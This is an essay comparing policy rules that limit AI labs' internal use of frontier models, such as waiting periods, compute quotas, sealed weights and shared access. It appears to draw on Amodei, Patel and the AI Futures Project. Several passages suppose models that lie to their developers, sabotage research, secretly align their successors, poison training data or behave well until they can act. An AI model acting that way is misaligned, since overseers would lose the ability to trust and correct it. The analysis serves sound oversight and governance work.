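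The speed limit matters most for private use. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's passage on it in full. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei points out that self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, labs have used models to write code that filters training data, which worries hardly anyone. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without any person understanding how, and the successor would do the same. Amodei wants to draw the line somewhere between the two.

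If each model has to help build the next one, a waiting period sets a minimum time between generations. A wait of *D* days allows at most 365/*D* generations a year, however fast the models work, which is about six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait. Labs don't move much faster than this today, so the rule would slow them only a little at first. On METR's trend, a new model's time horizon is about 1.8 times that of a model 90 days older, and researchers could keep using the older one during the wait. But if a model could train its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would limit the lab to four generations a year instead of 52.

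The wording leaves two gaps. A lab could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, each not "significantly" better than the one before, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had completed its wait. It is also unclear when the wait starts, because labs let staff use early versions of a model. A law could close this second gap by restricting the early versions too and starting the wait only when training ends.

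Checking compliance would be harder than fixing a rule's wording, because someone would have to read the staff's requests to the model. Embedded evaluators could do that at a company that allowed them.

### What Anthropic may still do during its 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait without being asked. For 14 days after it trains a model that pushes the frontier forward, its staff may not use the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", in a passage that Häggström also quotes. This rules out one purpose. During the two weeks, Anthropic may still:

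- sell the new model, or give it to partners and government agencies;
- test it, and use it for safety and security research;
- use it for mathematics, biology, product design and the company's ordinary business;
- do research on more capable models with the help of any older model, including the previous best one;
- train the successor, as long as the new model doesn't help.

The restriction ends on day 15. Some cases in between are hard to classify, such as an engineer asking the new model to speed up software that both serves customers and runs training experiments. Because of the words "aimed at", the classification depends on the engineer's intention, which Anthropic judges.

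The company has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei reasonably called the delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But existing models keep running in the meantime. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Moving staff may be the stronger restraint. More than 100 technical employees are leaving the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams for safety and security projects, and they can't develop better training methods while they do that work.

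Another measure restricted internal use directly. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment" of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The delay went further than the 14-day rule because it presumably affected staff who had nothing to do with AI research. Press accounts don't give the length of the delay or the number of employees who kept access.

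### Is a two-week wait worth having?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says the 14-day offer nearly leaves him speechless. If Anthropic were six model generations away from losing the ability to stop its own AI, he writes, six 14-day waits would total 84 days, less than three months. He considers even this generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during each wait. Under Amodei's proposed law, six waits would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months.

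Häggström is right about the numbers. On METR's trend, a model's time horizon is only about 9% longer than that of a model two weeks older, so Anthropic's researchers give up very little. A 14-day wait would also permit 26 generations a year, so it would hardly slow development. Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait but won't adopt it unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, unconditionally.

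The case for the short rule is that it sets up a procedure Anthropic can extend. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). To obey the rule, Anthropic has to sort its staff's requests by purpose, send the forbidden ones to an older model and keep records. It can then use the same system to extend the wait from two weeks to three months. Embedded evaluators could also find out where the rule fails in practice before Congress writes one.

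History gives some support for starting with a limited rule. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals. Within five years its members had agreed to phase them out almost entirely by 1996. The partial test ban of 1963 is less encouraging, since a ban on underground tests took decades to follow. The Montreal case also differs from AI because chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell, and a lab has no substitute for its best model.

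A company can also easily shorten a voluntary waiting period. This year Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same reasoning could end the 14-day wait whenever OpenAI or Google took the lead. So the argument about building a mechanism is much stronger for a law than for a promise. Amodei seems to agree, and he wants the states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports him on this. If such a law passed, California might be able to lengthen a federal waiting period that Congress refused to change.

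### Release first, research later

Patel would keep Amodei's waiting period but start it later. Under his amendment, a lab could use a model to build its successor only after the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days. Access to a version with extra safeguards would count. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

This year's events show how much the starting point matters. The table uses February 24, when internal use of Mythos Preview began, as the end of its training, and June 9, when Fable 5 came out, as its public release. The last row is a rule from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project that would bar labs from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended.

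| Rule | First day Anthropic could have used the model for AI research |
|---|---|
| No rule | February 24 |
| Anthropic's 14 days | March 10 |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | April 25 to May 25 |
| Patel's 90 days in public | September 7 |
| Nine months after training | November 24 |

Patel's date would be later still if the days in June when Fable 5 was off the market didn't count. In practice it might have been earlier, because Anthropic would have had a strong reason to release the model sooner. That incentive is the amendment's attraction, but it is also a danger. In the spring, Anthropic could spend fifteen weeks on safeguards while its researchers carried on. Under Patel's rule, every extra week on safeguards would also have held up AI research by a week, so a company in a close race might release a model before it was ready, even though Patel says labs should take the time they need.

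A week earlier, in *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposed a simpler version, under which labs could use only publicly released models for their own research, with no wait after release. Using METR's data on Anthropic, Brinton calculated that from late February to late September, the company's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. Either rule would take this lead away from Anthropic's AI researchers, but would not stop the company from using its internal models for drug design, or a government from using them for espionage.

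The release date is public, so half of the rule is easy to check. But a company could technically comply by offering the model at a prohibitive price, or to only a few hundred users. The law would have to define how much access counts as public, and someone would have to confirm that the public model was as capable as the internal one.

### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research?

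Patel argues mainly on safety grounds. If a lab doesn't trust a model with customers, he writes, it should trust it even less to build the next generation. He compares keeping such a model for internal use to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. He thinks the problems a lab must solve before a public release are "a subset of the ones you have to solve anyway" before self-improvement. For instance, he argues, a monitor that can't catch a model helping somebody make a bioweapon would certainly miss a swarm of agents poisoning the next model's training data.

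But a model can pose one of these risks without the other. A model that obeys every instruction and knows how to make a deadly virus would be reckless to offer to millions of strangers, but fairly safe for a few hundred vetted engineers to use for writing code. A model that knows no biology but lies to its developers whenever it can might serve customers for years without harm, but letting it design its successor could be a disaster. Developers deal with the first danger by filtering users' requests, and with the second by confining the model and monitoring it. Anthropic's decisions in November followed this division. It delayed the public release of new models because its misuse filters were not good enough, and it limited internal use of one model for reasons related to testing, monitoring and controls.

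So Patel is wrong that the public's safeguards are always a subset of the lab's, but he is right about models that a lab withholds because it can't control them, which matter most here. There is also reason to doubt that labs take the internal danger as seriously as this distinction requires. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that, many times, "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A lab that wants to withhold a model from the public but still use it for research should have to show that it is withholding the model because outsiders could misuse it, and that its internal controls work.

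A period of public use without trouble would be weak evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports the amendment but is less convinced that 90 days would show this. A customer's chatbot has no chance to tamper with a training run, and a model that intended to do so would have good reason to behave well until it could.

### What rivals would gain from earlier release

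Releasing models earlier also helps competitors, including Chinese ones. They can train their own models on a public model's answers, a method called distillation. Lifland and colleagues count it as a benefit of slowing American labs that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. Patel's rule would reduce that benefit.

Oddly, this rule would also make the developer the only company that couldn't use its model for AI research during the 90 days. Patel anticipates this, and suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that adversaries couldn't use them for it during the wait. If the refusals failed completely, a foreign lab would get a three-month head start with the model, nearly half the seven-month lead that Finke estimates America has over China. Brinton thinks the United States would keep its lead under the simpler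 rule. That may be right, because distillation copies a model's abilities more easily than the methods used to build it.

The refusals would also make the rule less fair. Like Fable 5's first users, university researchers and small companies would get a public model that wouldn't help with the work the developer values most. Nobody would learn during the public period how the model behaves when it does AI research, because it would refuse to do any.

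### Limits on a lab's own computing

Lifland and colleagues would limit how much of its computing power a company can use for itself. In one option, the company would have to use at least 70% of that computing power for inference for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would be left for private uses, including training new models and running withheld ones.

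AdamYedidia quotes Patel's figures from a leaked investor letter, which estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. A 5% limit would cut that share at least fourteenfold, apart from whatever Anthropic moved into published safety work. No waiting period would restrict private use nearly as much. The limit would also cover private uses that a waiting period doesn't, because a lab's drug designers and financial traders would have to share the same 5%.

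Auditors inside the company would count chips and hours, which is easier than judging what each researcher is trying to do. Research that makes a model safer is often hard to distinguish from research that makes it more capable, so auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from the chips set aside for safety, with limited exceptions. A lab that used those chips to make its models more capable would be giving the discovery to its competitors.

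Even so, 5% of a very large number can be a lot. Suppose a lab has the equivalent of a million H100s and runs them at 40% of full speed. Its private share is 50,000 chips, which deliver

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about 58 days. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the models' capabilities regularly and change the shares if progress is too fast.

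These rules would slow everything a lab's best researchers do and expose some trade secrets. Some safety work, such as testing whether a model can design a pathogen, can't be published, so someone would have to supervise the exceptions. Customers would probably benefit, since labs would have a lot of computing power that they could sell but not use themselves. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing for AI research but prefers to stop the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He has a point, since limiting research to a fixed share of computing would slow a careful company as much as a careless one.

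The paper recommends choosing either the nine-month rule or these shares. If METR's trend continued, the rule would leave a lab's newest model with a time horizon nearly six times that of the best model it could use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues add that the delay would postpone the day when models can sabotage research or secretly align their successors to themselves. But auditors would have to be able to recognise AI research, as they would under Amodei's shorter wait.

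Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's activities were, and the law would set a ceiling, for example 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that ceiling for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Nobody can measure this risk now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to seize control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A risk ceiling would also permit any private use that was safe, however unfair it was to everyone else.

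OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit could apply to both withheld and released models, but a lab could still keep models below the limit to itself.

### Locking the weights away

The pausers could also agree to put a withheld model into storage. The owner would encrypt the weights, delete every other copy and split the key among several custodians, so that none could decrypt the weights alone.

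In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a key among several custodians. Suppose the key is the number 7. The owner picks a secret slope, such as 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Three custodians each get one point on the line, (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where it crosses *x* = 0. A line through a single point can cross *x* = 0 anywhere, so a custodian acting alone learns nothing about the key. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic. For an agreement between the United States and China, the negotiators could choose a version in which the key could be recovered only if both governments consented.

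The mathematics is sound, but it protects only the copy in the vault. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so no inspector can prove that an engineer didn't keep a copy. Chip monitoring might catch a hidden copy running at scale, but probably not one that a small team used to look for software flaws.

A government can also break a seal openly. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stored about 8,000 spent fuel rods in sealed cans under international inspection. In December 2002 it broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a plutonium bomb. The seals provided a useful warning, but they didn't keep the plutonium out of a weapon. Sealed weights would offer even less protection if one government held a whole copy of a model's key as well as a share of it.

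Storing the weights unused would stop all private use, from AI research to espionage. It is the most complete rule here but also the most wasteful, because nobody could study why the model deceived its developers or use it to find flaws in hospital software. Storage makes the most sense for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to run. For other models, keeping the weights in one monitored data centre and allowing approved work there would preserve much of their value.

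### Access for other states

Shared access would address unfairness differently, by letting the owner keep using the model and giving other countries a right to use it too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions went unused, which suggests that this right shouldn't depend on the owner's goodwill.

A better nuclear precedent is the reserve of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency owns in Kazakhstan, which it finished setting up in 2019. A country whose supply is disrupted for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it meets conditions agreed in advance. An AI agreement could set aside a share of the computing power that runs a withheld model and let an international body allocate it. Under such an agreement, ENISA could have appealed to that body when it lost its invitation to use Mythos Preview.

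Access of this kind is easy to verify, because users notice at once when it stops or gets worse. But each new user creates another opportunity for misuse and distillation, and a government that got the model to protect its hospitals could also use it to attack another country's. Foreign ministries would also hesitate to enter secrets into a system hosted in California. The owner could run the model in a data centre in a neutral location, on hardware that hides the requests, but then nobody could check them for misuse.

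Sharing access also does not slow self-improvement. If other states may use the model only for medicine and cyber defence while its developer uses it to build the next one, the gap between them keeps growing and the offer starts to look like poor compensation. Sharing would work best alongside a ban on anyone, including the developer, using the model for AI research.

### Exceptions for safety and defence

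Any strict rule will have exceptions, since almost nobody wants to forbid the study of a dangerous model or the repair of a power grid. The smallpox laboratories and the pause on virus experiments suggest some conditions for granting them. Someone other than the user should approve each project. The permission should specify the model, the purpose and the amount of computing power, and it should lapse unless the supervisor renews it. Publishing the number of exceptions, if not their details, would let outsiders notice when they were becoming routine.

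A supervisor who works in secret may approve nearly everything. From 1979 to 2012, the American court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected 11 of roughly 33,900 government applications. Its presiding judge later said this figure was misleading because the court often demanded changes first, and that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially. A secret reviewer can therefore improve what an agency does, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewer is careful or compliant.

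For safety research, the published share that Lifland and colleagues propose is a good default, with private work as the exception. A rule for defence is harder to write because the same search for flaws serves both protection and attack. One way to separate them might be to require any agency that uses a withheld model under a defensive exception to report every flaw it finds to the software's maker within, say, 90 days. Intelligence agencies would lose some opportunities to spy and would object. They could also hide a flaw without the maker knowing. Still, an inspector general could check the logs for unreported flaws, which is a more definite test than whether a use counts as defence.

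### Which rules could bind a government?

Many of these rules rely on a government to supervise a company. If the user is the Pentagon or the Chinese army, the supervisor and the user report to the same leaders.

| Rule | Private uses it stops | Whom it could bind | How well outsiders can check it | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | AI research with the newest model, for a time | Companies; agencies if the law includes them | Poorly without access to requests | Little speed now, more if progress accelerates |
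| Public release before research | AI research with unreleased models | Companies | Well for the release date, poorly for use | Control over who gets the capability |
| Limits on internal computing | Most large-scale use inside a lab | Companies | Fairly well, by auditing chips and customers | Much of a lab's progress and some secrets |
| Sealed weights | All use | Companies, and governments that accept foreign custodians | Well for the vault, poorly for hidden copies | Safety research and defence |
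| Shared access | None; it spreads the benefits | Governments, by treaty | Very well | Exclusive use and some protection against misuse |
| Supervised exceptions | Whatever the supervisor refuses | Anyone who accepts the supervisor | Poorly if the reviews are secret | Speed and some secrecy |

Defining which developers a law covers would solve part of the problem. A framework for legislation that Anthropic published in June uses thresholds for spending as well as revenue, and lists automated AI research among the four risks it covers. A spending threshold would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which the state laws largely miss, but it would cover a military laboratory only if the law also said that a public agency can be a developer. Patel's rule could hardly apply to a military laboratory, because no army would release its best model to the public for 90 days. The laboratory would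 have to stop using the model for AI research or get an exemption, and it would probably get the exemption. Limits on computing have a similar gap, since an intelligence agency that rents a model from a lab is an outside customer.

Legislatures can restrict their own government's weapons research. In 1993 Congress forbade the Energy Department to do research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, with an exception for work on the safety and reliability of existing weapons. Congress repealed the ban ten years later, after President George W. Bush's administration argued that it was discouraging useful research. Congress could add a similar ban to the law that funds the Pentagon, forbidding the use of withheld models to build their successors, and committee staff with security clearances could check compliance. A foreign government would reasonably want more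 than a domestic law, because a majority in Congress could repeal it without asking anyone abroad.

Leaving sealed weights with a foreign custodian or sharing access under a treaty is harder to undo quietly, because another country would know when the arrangement ended. Governments would also find these rules the hardest to accept. A waiting period for AI research might be a more realistic first agreement between two governments, since it is easier to verify than a limit on espionage and wouldn't require either government to reveal any spying.
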